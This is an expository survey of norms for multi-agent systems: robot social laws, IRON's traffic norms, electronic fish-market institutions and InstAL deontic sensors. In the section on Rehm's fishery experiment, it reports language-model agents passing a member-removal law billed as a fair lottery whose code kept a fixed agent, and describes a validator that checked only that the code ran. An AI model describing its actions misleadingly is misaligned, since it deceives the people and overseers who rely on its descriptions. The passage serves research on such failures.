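The second law does much better, with robots that can see the squares next to them. Simple rules such as "give way to the right" soon lead to deadlock, for instance when four robots arrive at a crossing together and each waits for the one on its right. The second law instead lays a coarse network of one-way streets over the grid, with neighbouring streets running in opposite directions. The first robot to reach a junction goes first. A robot may turn only a small fixed number of times before it enters the block that contains its destination, and inside the block it follows a prescribed circuit.

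Under this law, a robot that could reach its goal in t steps alone takes t + 2n time units plus smaller terms. For a goal n steps away, that is about three times as long as it would take alone, regardless of the grid's size. Most of the delay is spent waiting inside the block, where the robot can switch its engine off, so over long distances it uses hardly more energy than it would alone.

The wait keeps robots from having to stop and start, which takes extra time and energy. If the first move after a stop takes only 1.5 time units instead of 1, the designer can drop the wait, and journeys take about 1.5t. Shoham and Tennenholtz conclude that building robots that accelerate well may be more worthwhile than giving them a sophisticated communication system.

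| Law | Number of robots | Can robots see their neighbours? | Guaranteed time | Goal 100 steps away, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single loop | Fewer than n | No | At most n² − 1 | At most 9,999 |
| One-way streets, with the wait | Around √n | Yes | t + 2n, plus smaller terms | About 300 |
| One-way streets, no wait, cheap restarts | Around √n | Yes | About 1.5t | About 150 |
| One large circuit | Fewer than n | No | 4n | 400 |

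The large circuit in the last row is a compromise for crowded grids. On one stretch of each lap, robots may choose among several shortest paths. A robot with several errands may need more than one lap to finish them.

### What the designer has to assume

If a robot's battery dies on square 9 of the small grid, the next robot round the loop cannot see it and drives into it within fifteen steps. The guarantee holds only if every robot does what the law requires at every tick, so a breakdown voids it just as disobedience does. Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledged this and did not settle how vulnerable such a society would be to rogue agents.

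Some robots would have a reason to break the social law. A robot on square 1 that sees that squares 15 and 16 are empty can save 14 steps by moving straight up to 16. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* points out more generally that obeying a social law may not be "stable", because an agent might do better by breaking it while everyone else complies. Tennenholtz (1998) accepted that the theory had neglected this problem, which matters most when different designers build the agents. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) still lists why a self-interested agent would comply among the open questions, and treats the choice of a law as an auction among agents with private information.

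When things can go wrong by chance, a designer may prefer a stricter law. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (2026) multiplies a law's promised benefit to an agent, E, by a robustness factor, α, to get the benefit the agent can count on. A speed limit of 10 miles per hour for self-driving cars would have a high α and a low E. If α is 0.99 and E is 10, the result is 9.9. A looser law with an α of 0.8 and an E of 20 is less reliable but gives 16. Different agents may rank the two laws differently, so the legislator still has to decide how much weight to give each agent's benefit.

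The designer also has to foresee every relevant state. Suppose somebody leaves a pallet on one square of the small grid. No loop can now visit each remaining square exactly once. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard, every step changes the colour a robot is on, so a closed loop must contain equally many squares of each colour, but the pallet leaves eight of one and seven of the other. The law is therefore obsolete, and the robots have no procedure for replacing it.

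### Rules written after the collisions

The alternative is to write the rules while the system runs. Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2013), in *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems*, argue that designing norms in advance does not suit open systems, because their membership and possible states change over time. Their program, IRON, starts with no norms, monitors the traffic from outside, and adds a norm when it detects a collision.

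IRON was tested on a simulated crossroads of 19 by 19 cells, with three cars entering at every tick. A norm's condition describes the left, centre and right cells in front of a car. When two cars collide, IRON creates a norm for the situation one tick earlier, such as an obligation to stop if there is a car on the left heading right.

IRON then scores each norm on effectiveness, based on what happens when cars obey it, and necessity, based on what happens when they disobey. For effectiveness, a collision counts five times as much as a safe outcome, so a norm that cars obeyed 20 times with one collision scores 19/(19 + 5) = 0.79. For necessity, a collision counts double, so a norm with six collisions in ten violations scores 12/(12 + 4) = 0.75. IRON keeps a running average of each score and drops norms that average very low on either. When several norms differ in only one cell and all score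 well, it merges them into one that ignores that cell.

Disobedience breaks the guarantee on Shoham and Tennenholtz's grid, but it is useful to IRON, which would have no evidence about whether a norm was needed if every car always complied.

In the main experiment, cars ignored the norms 30% of the time, and IRON settled on a stable set in all 100 runs. In a typical run, the first collision came at tick 13 and IRON created its last new norm at tick 3,215. It ended with four norms, which prevented collisions as long as cars obeyed them. Three cells with six possible entries each allowed 216 norms and more than 10⁶⁵ sets of norms, but IRON had tried only 16 norms and 20 sets.

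One of the four norms required cars to give way to the left. Violations often caused collisions, and the norm scored 0.90 for necessity. Another required cars to stop behind a car travelling in the same direction. It scored only 0.33 because violations were usually harmless, but without it cars would occasionally have crashed.

Cars took 19 ticks on average to cross an empty junction, 27.1 under IRON's norms (a 42% delay) and 46.1 with traffic lights (a 143% delay). These lights are a weak baseline because they let cars enter from only one of the four approaches at a time. IRON's tolerance of violations is more impressive, since it found a stable set of norms in every run with violation rates of up to 50% and failed completely only above 80%.

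However, IRON can't regulate a danger until an accident has occurred. In the typical run, at least one dangerous situation had no norm for more than 3,000 ticks. That delay is acceptable in a simulator, but hardly in a hospital corridor. The designer no longer needs to foresee every state, but must still define in advance what counts as a conflict. The resulting norms also depend on which accidents happen to occur. At violation rates below 50%, a hundred runs produced about twenty different sets of norms.

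Later systems address other weaknesses. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (2017) describes a program that generates traffic norms. Once all cars have adopted these norms, no car has an incentive to switch to a different set. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) mentions one method that weighs conflicting objectives and another that creates norms when agents request them.

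### Agents that legislate for themselves

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, September 2026) goes further and lets the agents write and pass the laws. Five language-model agents share a simulated lake for up to twelve rounds. Each needs seven units of fish per round, and an agent that falls short and has no savings starves. The fish left after each harvest double, up to the lake's capacity. If the capacity is 100, the agents can take 50 units per round indefinitely, and together they need only 35.

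In an earlier experiment with the same kind of fishery, *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), agents elected leaders who proposed policies, but each agent still decided privately how much to catch. In Rehm's version, the laws take effect automatically. After each harvest, the agents talk, and each may propose a law as a short Python program. A law can cap catches, set penalties, redistribute savings or remove a member. Software tests the law on a copy of the current situation and returns any errors to the agent that proposed it. The agents then see a one-sentence summary and a preview of the effects, and vote. A law that wins a majority runs every round until the agents amend or repeal it.

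Rehm ran eight models five times each, with and without lawmaking, on three versions of the lake. The table shows how often a group lasted twelve rounds without anyone starving. Members removed by law do not count as starved.

| Lake's capacity | Sustainable catch per round (35 needed) | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
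| Falls to 56 | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Lawmaking seems to help when there is enough fish, but the evidence is weak. The gain was nine more successful runs out of 40, which was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for making six comparisons. The effect also varied widely by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes in five runs to four, while Mistral Small 4 went from three to one.

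On the poorest lake, a sustainable catch of 28 feeds exactly four agents. Unless the group has savings, somebody must leave or starve. The agents understood this well enough to propose removals, but on this lake they passed only two of the 118 proposals whose preview named the members to be removed. Across all three lakes, they passed 531 of 2,171 proposals.

Rehm then took one law from the records and varied when its removal clause would take effect. Only 8% of votes were in favour when the clause applied at once and the preview showed who would be removed, compared with 55% when it would apply only in a later crisis and the preview showed no removal. Two-thirds of the voters mentioned the removal when they explained their votes, so most of them had noticed the clause. Still, a test against today's lake has the same limitation as a law computed in advance, because it cannot show what the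 rule will do in a situation that has not arisen yet.

Letting the models reason at length before they proposed and voted raised survival on the poorest lake from 2.5% to 27.5%, and all eleven groups that survived did so by removing members. Giving the group a treasury of 100 units at the start raised survival by the same amount. Ten of those eleven surviving groups shared out the treasury and kept all five members, and the other survived after removing a member. When a single agent could enact laws without a vote, survival was 15%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Removing members early may also help. All seven groups that first removed a member in the opening three rounds survived, compared with one of the six that waited until the second half of the game, although the groups that acted early may already have been doing better. These results come from one simulated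 fishery, and five of the eight models were the small, cheap versions in their families.

Before Rehm made any of these changes, two laws passed in runs on the poorest lake even though the preview listed their victims. One passed by three votes to two and removed four of the five agents, including its author. It was described as a fair lottery, but its code kept the agent that had been in the game for the fewest rounds. All five had been there from the start, so it kept the first agent on the list. The software had approved the law because it checked only that a proposal ran and obeyed the rules of the game, not that it matched its description.

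## The electronic fish market: software that blocks forbidden moves

The agents on Rehm's simulated lake could not break the laws they passed. Noriega designed a marketplace on a similar principle almost thirty years earlier, in the doctoral thesis *Agent Mediated Auctions* (1997). Noriega modeled it on the fish auction in Blanes, a town on Spain's Costa Brava. Researchers in Barcelona later developed the idea into general tools for building what they call electronic institutions.

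A program that enters such a market to buy fish has no information about the procedure and no way to predict whether the strangers it deals with will pay or deliver. An electronic institution compensates for this by checking every message before it takes effect and blocking those that break the rules.

### How Blanes sells fish

*Regulating Virtual Interactions* (Noriega, 2007) describes the traditional auction. Boats unload their catch in a hall run by an auction house. Staff label each box with its weight, variety and quality, and line the boxes up in the order the boats entered port. For each box, an auctioneer calls out a high price and keeps lowering it until a buyer says "mine". The buyer pays the auction house before taking the fish, and the auction house pays the fisherman and keeps a commission.

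This lets a buyer and a fisherman who have never met trade safely, because each has to trust only the auction house. The fish is already in the hall, and the auction house checked the buyer's credit before accepting any bids.

The procedure also defines what each act counts as. Saying "mine" counts as buying the box at the last price called, and anything else a buyer does during the calling counts as declining.

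### Roles, scenes and the routes between them

In an electronic institution, agents can only send messages and move from one conversation to another. Each agent plays a role, such as buyer, seller or auctioneer, and the rules apply to roles, not to individuals. Only the institution's own programs can play staff roles. An agent may never combine certain roles, such as dealing and settling accounts in De Vos's example, but it may be a buyer at one time and a seller at another.

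A scene is a conversation with one purpose. Blanes has scenes for admitting buyers, registering sellers' fish, auctioning it and settling accounts. The designer draws each scene as a diagram of states joined by arrows. Each arrow carries either a message pattern or a time limit, and the conversation moves along it when somebody sends a matching message or the time runs out. The only messages permitted at any moment are therefore those that match an arrow leading out of the current state. An arrow can also carry a condition, for example that a bid in a rising-price auction must exceed the previous one. The diagram also specifies how many agents may play each role, and at which states they may enter or leave.

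Transitions connect the scenes. At some, an agent chooses where to go next, and at others it must wait for other agents. An agent may also change roles at a transition. The performative structure is the map of all the scenes and transitions. In Blanes, a buyer goes from the entrance to admission, then to an auction room, and then to settlement or the exit.

A buyer's agent can be active in several auction rooms at once. *Modeling Agent Institutions*, by Fornara, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues, explains that the agent still has a single record of its credit. If it has €500 and spends €400 in one room, it has only €100 left for the others.

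Designers draw all this in a graphical editor called ISLANDER. *An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions* (Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, 2005) describes how the editor checks a design before any agent enters. It looks for references to things the designer never defined, states that a conversation can never reach, and places where an agent could get stuck. It also checks that agents can reach the scenes where they have to fulfil their obligations. A second program then simulates the market with different populations of traders, so that the designer can revise rules that work badly.

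### Settling the bill

De Vos sets out the messages that a buyer and the market's accountant exchange in the buyers' settlement scene. The buyer could be, for example, a restaurant's purchasing program.

The program begins by asking the accountant for a credit update of €500. The pattern for this message has blanks for the buyer, the accountant and the amount, which the program fills in. The accountant either accepts the request or denies it with a code for the reason. The patterns for these replies reuse the two names from the request, so the reply has to come from the same accountant and go to the same buyer. The program cannot grant itself credit, because only an accountant can send the acceptance.

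Later, the program requests a statement. The accountant replies with a list of goods and prices, for example €120 for hake and €45 for sardines. The program then sends a payment message for €165. The order of steps isn't completely fixed, since the request for credit appears on four arrows in the diagram and the request for a statement on three.

The amount in the payment message is another blank, so the pattern alone would accept a payment of €1. To require full payment, the designer has to add a condition comparing the amount with the total on the statement.

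A payment message also doesn't move money by itself. It counts as a payment only because of arrangements outside the software, such as the buyer's credit line and the auction house's contracts with banks. Noriega distinguishes these arrangements from the rules of conversation and notes that the tools handle those rules best.

### Where a forbidden message stops

Every outside agent has a governor, a program that belongs to the institution and relays everything the agent says. The agent has no other way to communicate with the market. Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004), in *AMELI*, describe how governors work in AMELI, the software that runs designs made in ISLANDER. Suppose that the designer has added the condition about full payment, and the restaurant's program tries to settle its €165 bill with €1:

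1. The program asks its governor to send the payment message in the settlement scene.
2. The governor checks the form of the request. It can refuse a malformed request or report that it doesn't understand, but this one is well formed, so it agrees to process it.
3. The governor forwards the message to the scene manager, another of the institution's programs, which keeps track of the conversation.
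4. The scene manager compares the message with the arrows leading out of the current state. The pattern fits, but the amount violates the condition.
5. The governor reports the failure and the reason to the restaurant's program. The accountant never receives the message, and the bill remains at €165.

Esteva and colleagues describe a real case from a market in which both buyers and sellers submit prices. A buyer named BIGWire tried to submit a demand for zero units at €18. The scene manager rejected it because it broke a condition in the design, and BIGWire's governor reported the failure. In the version Fornara and colleagues describe, the governor has its own copy of the rules and the current state, and itself decides whether to admit a message.

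The same software controls movement. If the program tries to leave without paying, its governor checks whether the design has a route out for buyers, and the scene manager allows it to leave only at a state where buyers may do so. The designer can place those states after payment, so a buyer in debt cannot leave.

### What a buyer's program needs to know

To take part, a program needs a communication channel to its governor and the market's vocabulary. It can query the governor for most other information, including which scenes it can reach, who is in a scene, the state of the conversation and the program's unmet obligations. The governor also uses rules to update the list of obligations. When the program accepts an offer, one rule adds the obligation to pay, and another removes it after payment.

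A developer can save even more work with a tool that generates the skeleton of an agent from the ISLANDER design. The skeleton can already move through the scenes, so the developer only has to add the code that makes decisions, such as how much to bid.

The program can also comply with norms it does not represent. De Vos separates general norms, such as that buyers must pay for what they take, from protocols, which are sequences of steps that normally ensure compliance with those norms. A program that follows the settlement protocol pays for its fish even if its developer programmed nothing about honesty. If it gets a step wrong, it loses some time and receives an explanation.

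However, the governor does not protect a buyer agent from its own bad judgement. If the agent says "mine" at €60 for a box worth €30, it buys the box at €60. The agent also has to trust the institution, which controls its governor. Arcos and colleagues address this with a monitoring tool that records every message and movement, so that owners can review what happened to their agents.

The tools have had at least one use outside the laboratory. MASFIT, which was developed from the electronic fish market, lets remote buyers send agents to real auctions in several ports at once while the people in each hall bid as before. A buyer can send a team of agents that share a buying plan and report prices to one another.

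### What blocking costs

A governor can stop only what passes through it:

| What a trader does | Does a governor receive it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Demands zero units | Yes | Blocked |
| Asks to leave before paying | Yes | Blocked, if the design requires payment first |
| Stays silent when payment is due | There is no message to check | The scene waits, or a time limit moves it on |
| Agrees by phone with a rival not to bid | No | Unnoticed |
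| Sells fish on the quay instead of in the hall | No | Unnoticed |

A governor can block forbidden moves, but it can't force a buyer to pay. Blanes therefore arranges credit before the bidding, so the auction house doesn't depend on the buyer's willingness to pay afterwards. Contracts between the auction house and the fishermen govern sales on the quay.

The designer also has to foresee the whole procedure. Two buying programs with the same strategy may bid the same price for a box. Noriega reports that such ties could deadlock the electronic auction until its designers added a rule for breaking them. Repeating the round would not help, because identical programs would tie again. ISLANDER's checks could hardly have revealed this problem, since they test whether a design is complete and consistent, not whether it suits the traders who will use it. According to De Vos, the technical challenge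 of the field is to prove that a protocol implements the more general norms behind it.

Finally, as King objected, blocking rules out justified violations. Suppose the cold store fails late in the day, and a regular customer offers to take twenty boxes at once and pay in the morning. A human auctioneer could break the house rule and save the fish. In the electronic market, the governor rejects the move because the diagram has no arrow for it, and the fish spoils. Blocking also provides less information than IRON got from cars that disobeyed its traffic norms. A log of blocked messages shows what traders tried to do, but not whether it would have done harm.

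### Obligations that agents can fail to meet

JaCaMo, a platform for programming agents together with their environment and organisation, gives agents more choice. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* explains its norm language, in which an obligation names an agent, a goal, a deadline and a condition that must continue to hold. In the fish market, the restaurant's program might have to pay €165 by noon as long as the sale stands, but nothing stops it from spending the money elsewhere. The obligation becomes fulfilled if the program pays in time, unfulfilled if noon comes first, and inactive if the auction house cancels the sale because the hake was bad.

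The language can also block acts, so for each prohibition a designer can choose to make the act impossible or to oblige another agent to respond to it. The original language has no separate notion of a sanction. It represents a fine as an obligation on someone to collect it.

The 2024 paper extends the language with sanction rules, which an agent can apply itself. In its example, Alice has three seconds to achieve a goal. If she fails and is not in an emergency, the rules produce a fine of 20. A second norm multiplies the fine by ten and obliges Bob to collect 200 from her within two seconds. If Bob fails, he faces removal from the system. The electronic fish market leaves no room for a judgement like the emergency exception unless its designer has drawn an arrow for it.

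The paper's larger example is a laboratory plant that fills bottles with yogurt. One agent manages each filling station, and another estimates how fast liquid flows through the valve. A bottle with too much or too little yogurt violates a norm. The station's agent then updates its record of the valve agent and, if the record has become poor enough, orders a correction to the estimate. After three violations in a row, it has the valve cleaned. After five, the agent in charge of the plant stops sending orders to the station and calls for a manual repair.

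These sanctions are closer to repairs than to punishments. They are a good argument against relying on governors everywhere, because software cannot stop a clogged valve from underfilling a bottle. The violation is also useful because it reveals a fault in the valve. However, the paper leaves tests in the real plant to future work, and it assumes that agents always carry out the chosen sanctions, which would not be a safe assumption in a market of competing traders.

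### Who wants blocking, and who does not

Noriega favours strict blocking for electronic commerce, where the interactions are simple, the same rules should apply every day, and everyone needs to know in advance who is liable for what. He considers it a poor fit for medicine because doctors must handle unusual patients and unforeseen developments. Public procurement is in between because it follows standard steps but leaves some decisions to officials' discretion. Noriega asks whether the software should record an official's improper decision, penalise it or call in a human authority, but he does not decide.

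*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* objects that central enforcement becomes impractical in large, widely distributed systems, and that it usually relies on blocking, which limits agents' autonomy. The first objection is weaker against AMELI because each agent has its own governor and the institution's programs can run on many machines. The second depends on what the agents would do with their autonomy. A fish buyer has little legitimate reason to bid money it doesn't have, but a doctor may need to depart from a treatment protocol.

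Fornara and colleagues compare electronic institutions with two frameworks that allow violations. One of them, ANTE, is for business contracts that agents negotiate while the system runs, so nobody can set out the whole procedure in advance. A contract also may not specify what happens when a party doesn't perform. ANTE therefore monitors obligations and encourages compliance through fines or damage to an agent's reputation. Reputation damage works only if other agents consider reputation when choosing partners. Higher fines deter violations but make contracts riskier to sign, so ANTE adjusts its fines to avoid discouraging agents from making contracts.

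The builders of electronic institutions have since moved towards combining blocking with other responses to violations. *A Distributed Architecture for Norm-Aware Agent Societies*, by García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, separates what an agent tries to say from what the institution accepts as said. In its example, an agent agrees to buy a car for 1,200. The rules then oblige it to pay and prohibit it from asking to leave the payment scene. If it asks anyway, the institution records the attempt, and the designer can have the message discarded, the agent penalised, or both. The later version of the Barcelona tools that Fornara and colleagues describe can also respond to a violation with a corrective action instead of blocking it.

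This mixture suits the fish market well. The software can block bids without credit, because the check takes little computation and a buyer hardly ever has a good reason to make such a bid. It is better to allow late payment and penalize it, since the auction house may sometimes prefer a late payment to a spoiled catch. But once the software allows violations, a buyer's program needs more information than its next permitted message. It has to compare the penalty with the gain from paying late, which requires the kind of reasoning about norms that governors had made unnecessary. Some institutions block nothing and only advise agents and record what they do.

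## An institution that agents can consult: InstAL and deontic sensors

Since the mid-2000s, researchers at the University of Bath have built institutions for agents that do not know which norms currently apply or what an act would lead to under those norms. The institution receives reports of events, computes what they count as under its norms, and returns the result. It never acts itself, and the agent decides how to use the result.

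Lee, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Governing Intelligent Virtual Agent Behaviour with Norms*, designed such an institution for characters in the virtual world Second Life. When a disabled or elderly character joins a queue, custom requires the others to make room at the front. The institution detects the situation and sends the program behind each waiting character an obligation to make room. The program needs no rules of its own about queues. It moves its character if that fits its beliefs and goals. Otherwise it ignores the obligation and may face a sanction.

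### How InstAL computes the next state

The Bath group writes its institutions in InstAL, the language that treats any event without permission as a violation. The state of an InstAL institution is a list of the facts that currently hold: permissions, obligations, institutional powers, and facts about the domain, such as who has which file. Anything missing from the list counts as false.

Events change the list. "Generates" rules, which are counts-as rules with conditions attached, turn observed events into institutional ones. Li (2014), in *Normative Conflict Detection and Resolution in Cooperating Institutions*, gives the example of a shooting that counts as murder. "Initiates" and "terminates" rules then start and end facts. Corapi, Russo and colleagues (2011), in *Normative Design using Inductive Learning*, describe what happens after each observed event:

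1. The "generates" rules produce institutional events, which may generate further ones, until no more follow.
2. The institution adds a violation for every event that occurred without permission and every obligation that an agent failed to meet in time.
3. The "initiates" and "terminates" rules apply to all these events and produce the new list. Facts that no rule ends carry over unchanged.

Software translates the rules into a logic program for an answer-set solver, a general-purpose tool that finds every consistent way of making statements true or false under a given set of rules. A rule may contain the word "not", which here means that nothing in the program supports the statement that follows it. InstAL's strict default comes from one such built-in rule, which records a violation if an event occurs and its permission is not on the list.

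With a complete record of events, there is exactly one solution, and the computing time grows in proportion to the number of steps. If events are missing, the solver has to consider every way of filling the gaps, and the problem becomes NP-complete. Designers can deliberately leave events open to search for sequences that lead to unwanted outcomes. For an agent that needs advice, missing events are a disadvantage, because it gets several possible states instead of one.

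### Two handsets share a file

Mobile phones use a lot of power when they download over the phone network. *Normative Run-Time Reasoning for Institutionally-Situated BDI Agents* (Balke, De Vos and colleagues, 2011) studies a proposed remedy called a wireless grid. Each phone downloads part of a file and gets the rest from nearby phones over a short-range connection that uses less power. However, sending also drains the battery, so a selfish user would rather receive than send.

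In their example, the file has four chunks. A handset called Alice downloads x1 and x3 from the base station, and one called Bob downloads x2 and x4. Then they share. When a handset sends a chunk, this counts as sending by that handset and as receiving by the other. Receiving ends a handset's permission to receive again, and sending restores it. If they take turns, the state develops like this:

| Event | Alice has | Bob has | May Alice receive? | May Bob receive? |
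|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing begins | x1, x3 | x2, x4 | Yes | Yes |
| Alice sends x1 | x1, x3 | x1, x2, x4 | Yes | No |
| Bob sends x2 | x1, x2, x3 | x1, x2, x4 | No | Yes |
| Alice sends x3 | x1, x2, x3 | All four | Yes | No |
| Bob sends x4 | All four | All four | No | Yes |

Now suppose that Alice sends x3 soon after x1, before Bob has sent anything. The transfer takes effect because Bob still has the institutional power to receive, but it is also a violation because he no longer has permission. The violation generates a "misuse" event, which permanently removes Bob's power to receive and in effect expels him from the group.

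Bob loses nothing by being expelled, because by then it has the whole file. Balke and colleagues found the same weakness when they checked the rules. The whole community benefits if everyone complies, but the penalty has no effect on a handset that breaks the norm at the end. They reply that other handsets can still apply a penalty at the next encounter.

Oddly, the rules also let Alice put Bob in breach of the norm by sending him a second chunk. Sending automatically makes the other handset receive, so Bob cannot refuse it.

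### Why automatic expulsion disappears

The rules described so far belong to what Balke and colleagues call the design-time model, which they use to test the scheme before any handset runs it. This model has to simulate the world as well as the norms. It contains a clock, treats a handset and a radio channel as busy for four time steps per download, and assumes that the network never fails.

A running system needs none of this, because real or simulated handsets supply the events. Balke and colleagues therefore derive a smaller run-time model that keeps only the norms and the facts they depend on. The handsets also negotiate who downloads which chunk, which the design-time model fixed in advance. Each agreement creates a new copy of the institution with its own state. A program called the Governor, named after the governors in the fish market, updates these states and answers the handsets'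 queries, but does not block any actions.

Automatic expulsion is among the deleted rules. In the design-time model, removing Bob's power to receive stops Bob from receiving, because only what the rules generate can happen there. In a live network, the Governor can delete the power from its list, but Bob's radio will still pick up the next chunk. Balke and colleagues note that expulsion would work only if agents penalized themselves. Keeping the rule would also make the list wrong, because it would omit a chunk that Bob has.

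The run-time institution therefore records the violation and leaves the response to the other handsets, which may refuse to deal with Bob in future. This is a more realistic model of what an observer can do, but the norm has no effect unless other agents check the record and act on it.

### A sensor for norms

The 2011 Governor worked only with Jason, a platform for BDI agents. In *Deontic Sensors*, Padget, De Vos and Page (2018) turned the same idea into a web service that any agent platform can use. Just as a thermometer turns heat into a number that a program can read, a deontic sensor turns brute facts, such as an agent's actions, into institutional facts, such as that an act is permitted, prohibited, or must be performed before a deadline to avoid a violation.

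The service has four operations, each with its own web address. A client uploads a set of rules to create a model, then creates an instance of the model by naming the agents and objects involved. It then submits a query containing one or more events and reads the result. The agent platform usually acts as the client and passes the results to its agents along with their other percepts, so the agents need not know that the service exists.

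Each query produces a new state and leaves the old one intact, and the platform keeps track of which state is the real one. An agent can therefore ask about an act it has not yet taken. The platform submits the act as if it had happened, reads the consequences and discards the resulting state. The hospital robot could use such a query to find out what leaving the morphine on the counter would count as. The answer holds only if no other agent changes the situation before the robot acts.

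Padget, De Vos and Page demonstrate the sensor with a small program, also called Alice, whose goal is to perform an action governed by two institutions, *a* and *b*. At the start, its percepts show that both prohibit the action. Alice applies for a permit from *a*, and the next percepts show that *a* now permits the action while *b* still prohibits it. Alice then applies to *b* and, once both institutions permit the action, performs it.

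The code for this run has three plans. In the first, Alice performs the action if it has a permission and no prohibition. In the second, if *a* prohibits the action, Alice applies to *a* for a permit and tries again. The third does the same for *b*. Halfway through the run, Alice has a permission from one institution and a prohibition from the other, and it waits because its code lets any prohibition override a permission. The sensor supplied the current status of the action, but the programmer had to know in advance that permits existed and how to apply for them.

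Consulting a remote service takes time. In a load test between a laptop and a distant server, Padget, De Vos and Page sent batches of 2 to 250 queries and averaged the results over 100 runs. The largest batch contained 125 times as many queries as the smallest but took about six times as long, so the time per query fell roughly twentyfold. In a second test, 25 simulated agents with ten queries each took about seven times as long in total as one agent with two. Most of the time for a small batch is therefore spent on the network connection rather than the reasoning. The service suits a platform with many agents better than a single robot that needs one answer before its next step. The queries were synthetic, so the tests do not show how the service would perform with a large rulebook.

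### Tight and loose coupling

The alternative is to build the norms into the agent. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) and *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) both do this with AOPL, a language for stating what an agent may do, what it must do, and which of these norms take priority. The agent's planner uses these norms together with its model of the world. Designers can test the policy in advance. A policy is consistent if the solver finds at least one solution in every possible state, and categorical if it finds exactly one, which makes the policy unambiguous.

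This tight coupling avoids network delays. It also avoids misunderstandings about words, because an AOPL policy uses the same terms as the agent's model of the world. But the norms are then part of each agent's software, so when a norm changes, somebody has to update every agent that contains it.

Between the two extremes there are several intermediate arrangements. Charpenay, Baldoni and colleagues (2023), in *Governing Agents on the Web*, compare them using the allocation of donated organs. Hospitals' agents ask one another for organs under the norm that an agent must not accept an organ if it has already received a better offer. An agent that breaks this norm may have its future requests rejected. How much of this an institution can carry out depends on where it sits:

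| Place of the institution | Norms can change while agents run | Record of agents' conduct | Power to impose the sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside each agent | Only by changing every agent | No | No |
| Web server that agents read | Yes | No | No |
| Web server that agents also write to | Yes | Yes | Only if agents need something from it |
| Relay that forwards all messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
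| Another agent, on a par with the rest | Yes | Depends on the other agents | Depends on the other agents |

In the third row, the "something" could be a certificate that a hospital needs every time it accepts or rejects an organ. The server then receives notice of each decision and can refuse to issue the next certificate. The relay in the fourth row is similar to a fish-market governor, and can even change a hospital's acceptance into a rejection before passing it to the donor's hospital. A deontic sensor most resembles the server in the third row, but it has no certificates to issue or withhold.

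Charpenay and colleagues warn that light supervision is hard to tighten later. If agents have been communicating directly, sending everything through a relay means rebuilding all of them. Moving from a relay to a looser arrangement is easy, because the relay can redirect agents to a server.

The main benefit of loose coupling is that the rules become a separate product. A hospital could publish its delivery rules once, have an outside body check them, and let every supplier's robots consult them. Padget, De Vos and Page list certification and reuse among their aims, and complain that agents on other platforms cannot use the norms built into systems such as the fish market's.

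The institution and the agent platform need a common vocabulary. If a robot's platform reports "parcel left" and the institution's rules cover only "delivery", no rule applies. Li's version of InstAL ignores events it does not recognise. This is sensible when several institutions receive the same stream of events, but a violation can go undetected because the platform describes it in different terms. Li assumes that all parties share one set of terms. Padget, De Vos and Page treat the problem as open and suggest labelling messages with the vocabulary they use.

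The sensor also does not help with an agent that disregards it. An agent without the code to interpret a prohibition discards it as an unknown percept, and a norm-aware agent may understand the prohibition and still violate it. A platform could use the sensor's output to block prohibited actions, but it would have to control all of the agent's actions, as the fish market does.

### Repairing rules from examples

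Because the rules are separate from the agents, a designer can test and correct them without changing any agent's code. Corapi and colleagues built a tool for this, in which the designer describes a sequence of events and the expected outcome. If the rules give a different one, the tool searches for the smallest set of changes that would produce the expected outcome. It can add or delete rules or conditions within them.

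They tried it on file-sharing rules similar to those of the wireless grid. Agents had to share a block of data between downloads, except for privileged agents such as Charlie. The draft contained a mistyped variable, lacked the exception for privileged agents, and had no rule defining misuse. The designer supplied six downloads, and only the last should have been a violation.

The tool's first proposal added the exception correctly but deleted the mistyped condition instead of fixing it, so every agent counted as downloading at every moment. The proposal still satisfied the designer's example, which listed particular violations that should not occur but did not rule out others. Once the designer ruled out every violation except the last, the tool corrected the variable and added the missing rule. The final revision took 23 seconds to compute on an ordinary desktop computer of the time.

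The tool can use examples to fill gaps in the rules, but those examples may themselves be incomplete, just as instructions can be. Corapi and colleagues let the designer choose among the proposed repairs.

### When two institutions disagree

In Alice's case, one more application resolved the disagreement between the institutions, but often there is nothing to apply for. In 2011, for example, the British government reduced the hours that foreign students could work. Li points out that a university studentship may require a minimum number of teaching hours, so a student could be unable to satisfy both the visa and the studentship.

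Li distinguishes weak conflicts from strong ones. In a weak conflict, a fact holds in one institution but not in another, for example when one permits an act and the other doesn't. The agent can avoid breaking a norm by not acting. In a strong conflict, one institution requires an act that another does not permit, so the agent breaks a norm whatever it does.

In the main example, a Castle, its Lord and the Realm are three institutions with authority over the same people. All three require men over sixteen to serve in the army once they have registered. The Lord and the Realm then announce an exemption for only sons, but the Castle does not. The Castle still requires Tom, an only son, to serve, while the other two no longer permit it, which is a strong conflict.

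Li finds such cases by running all the institutions on the same sequence of events and having the solver compare their lists of facts after each event. An agent can test a course of action it is considering. A designer can have the solver try every sequence up to a chosen length, although finding no conflict in sequences of ten events does not rule out one at the eleventh.

Li's program then repairs the conflict with the same kind of search that Corapi and colleagues used, but it generates its own examples from the conflicts it has found. It needs a ranking of the institutions, and it changes the lower-ranked one as little as possible. The Castle ranks below the other two, so the program adds the condition "not an only son" to the Castle's rule that permits service and to its rule that requires it.

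This repair seems to create a new conflict, although Li states that repairs do not. Under the repaired rules, the Castle exempts Tom from the day he registers, whereas the Lord and the Realm exempt him only after their announcement. Between registration and the announcement, the Lord and the Realm require him to serve and the Castle does not permit it. Running the detection program again on the same events should reveal this conflict. The designer could then make the Castle's exemption depend on the announcement too.

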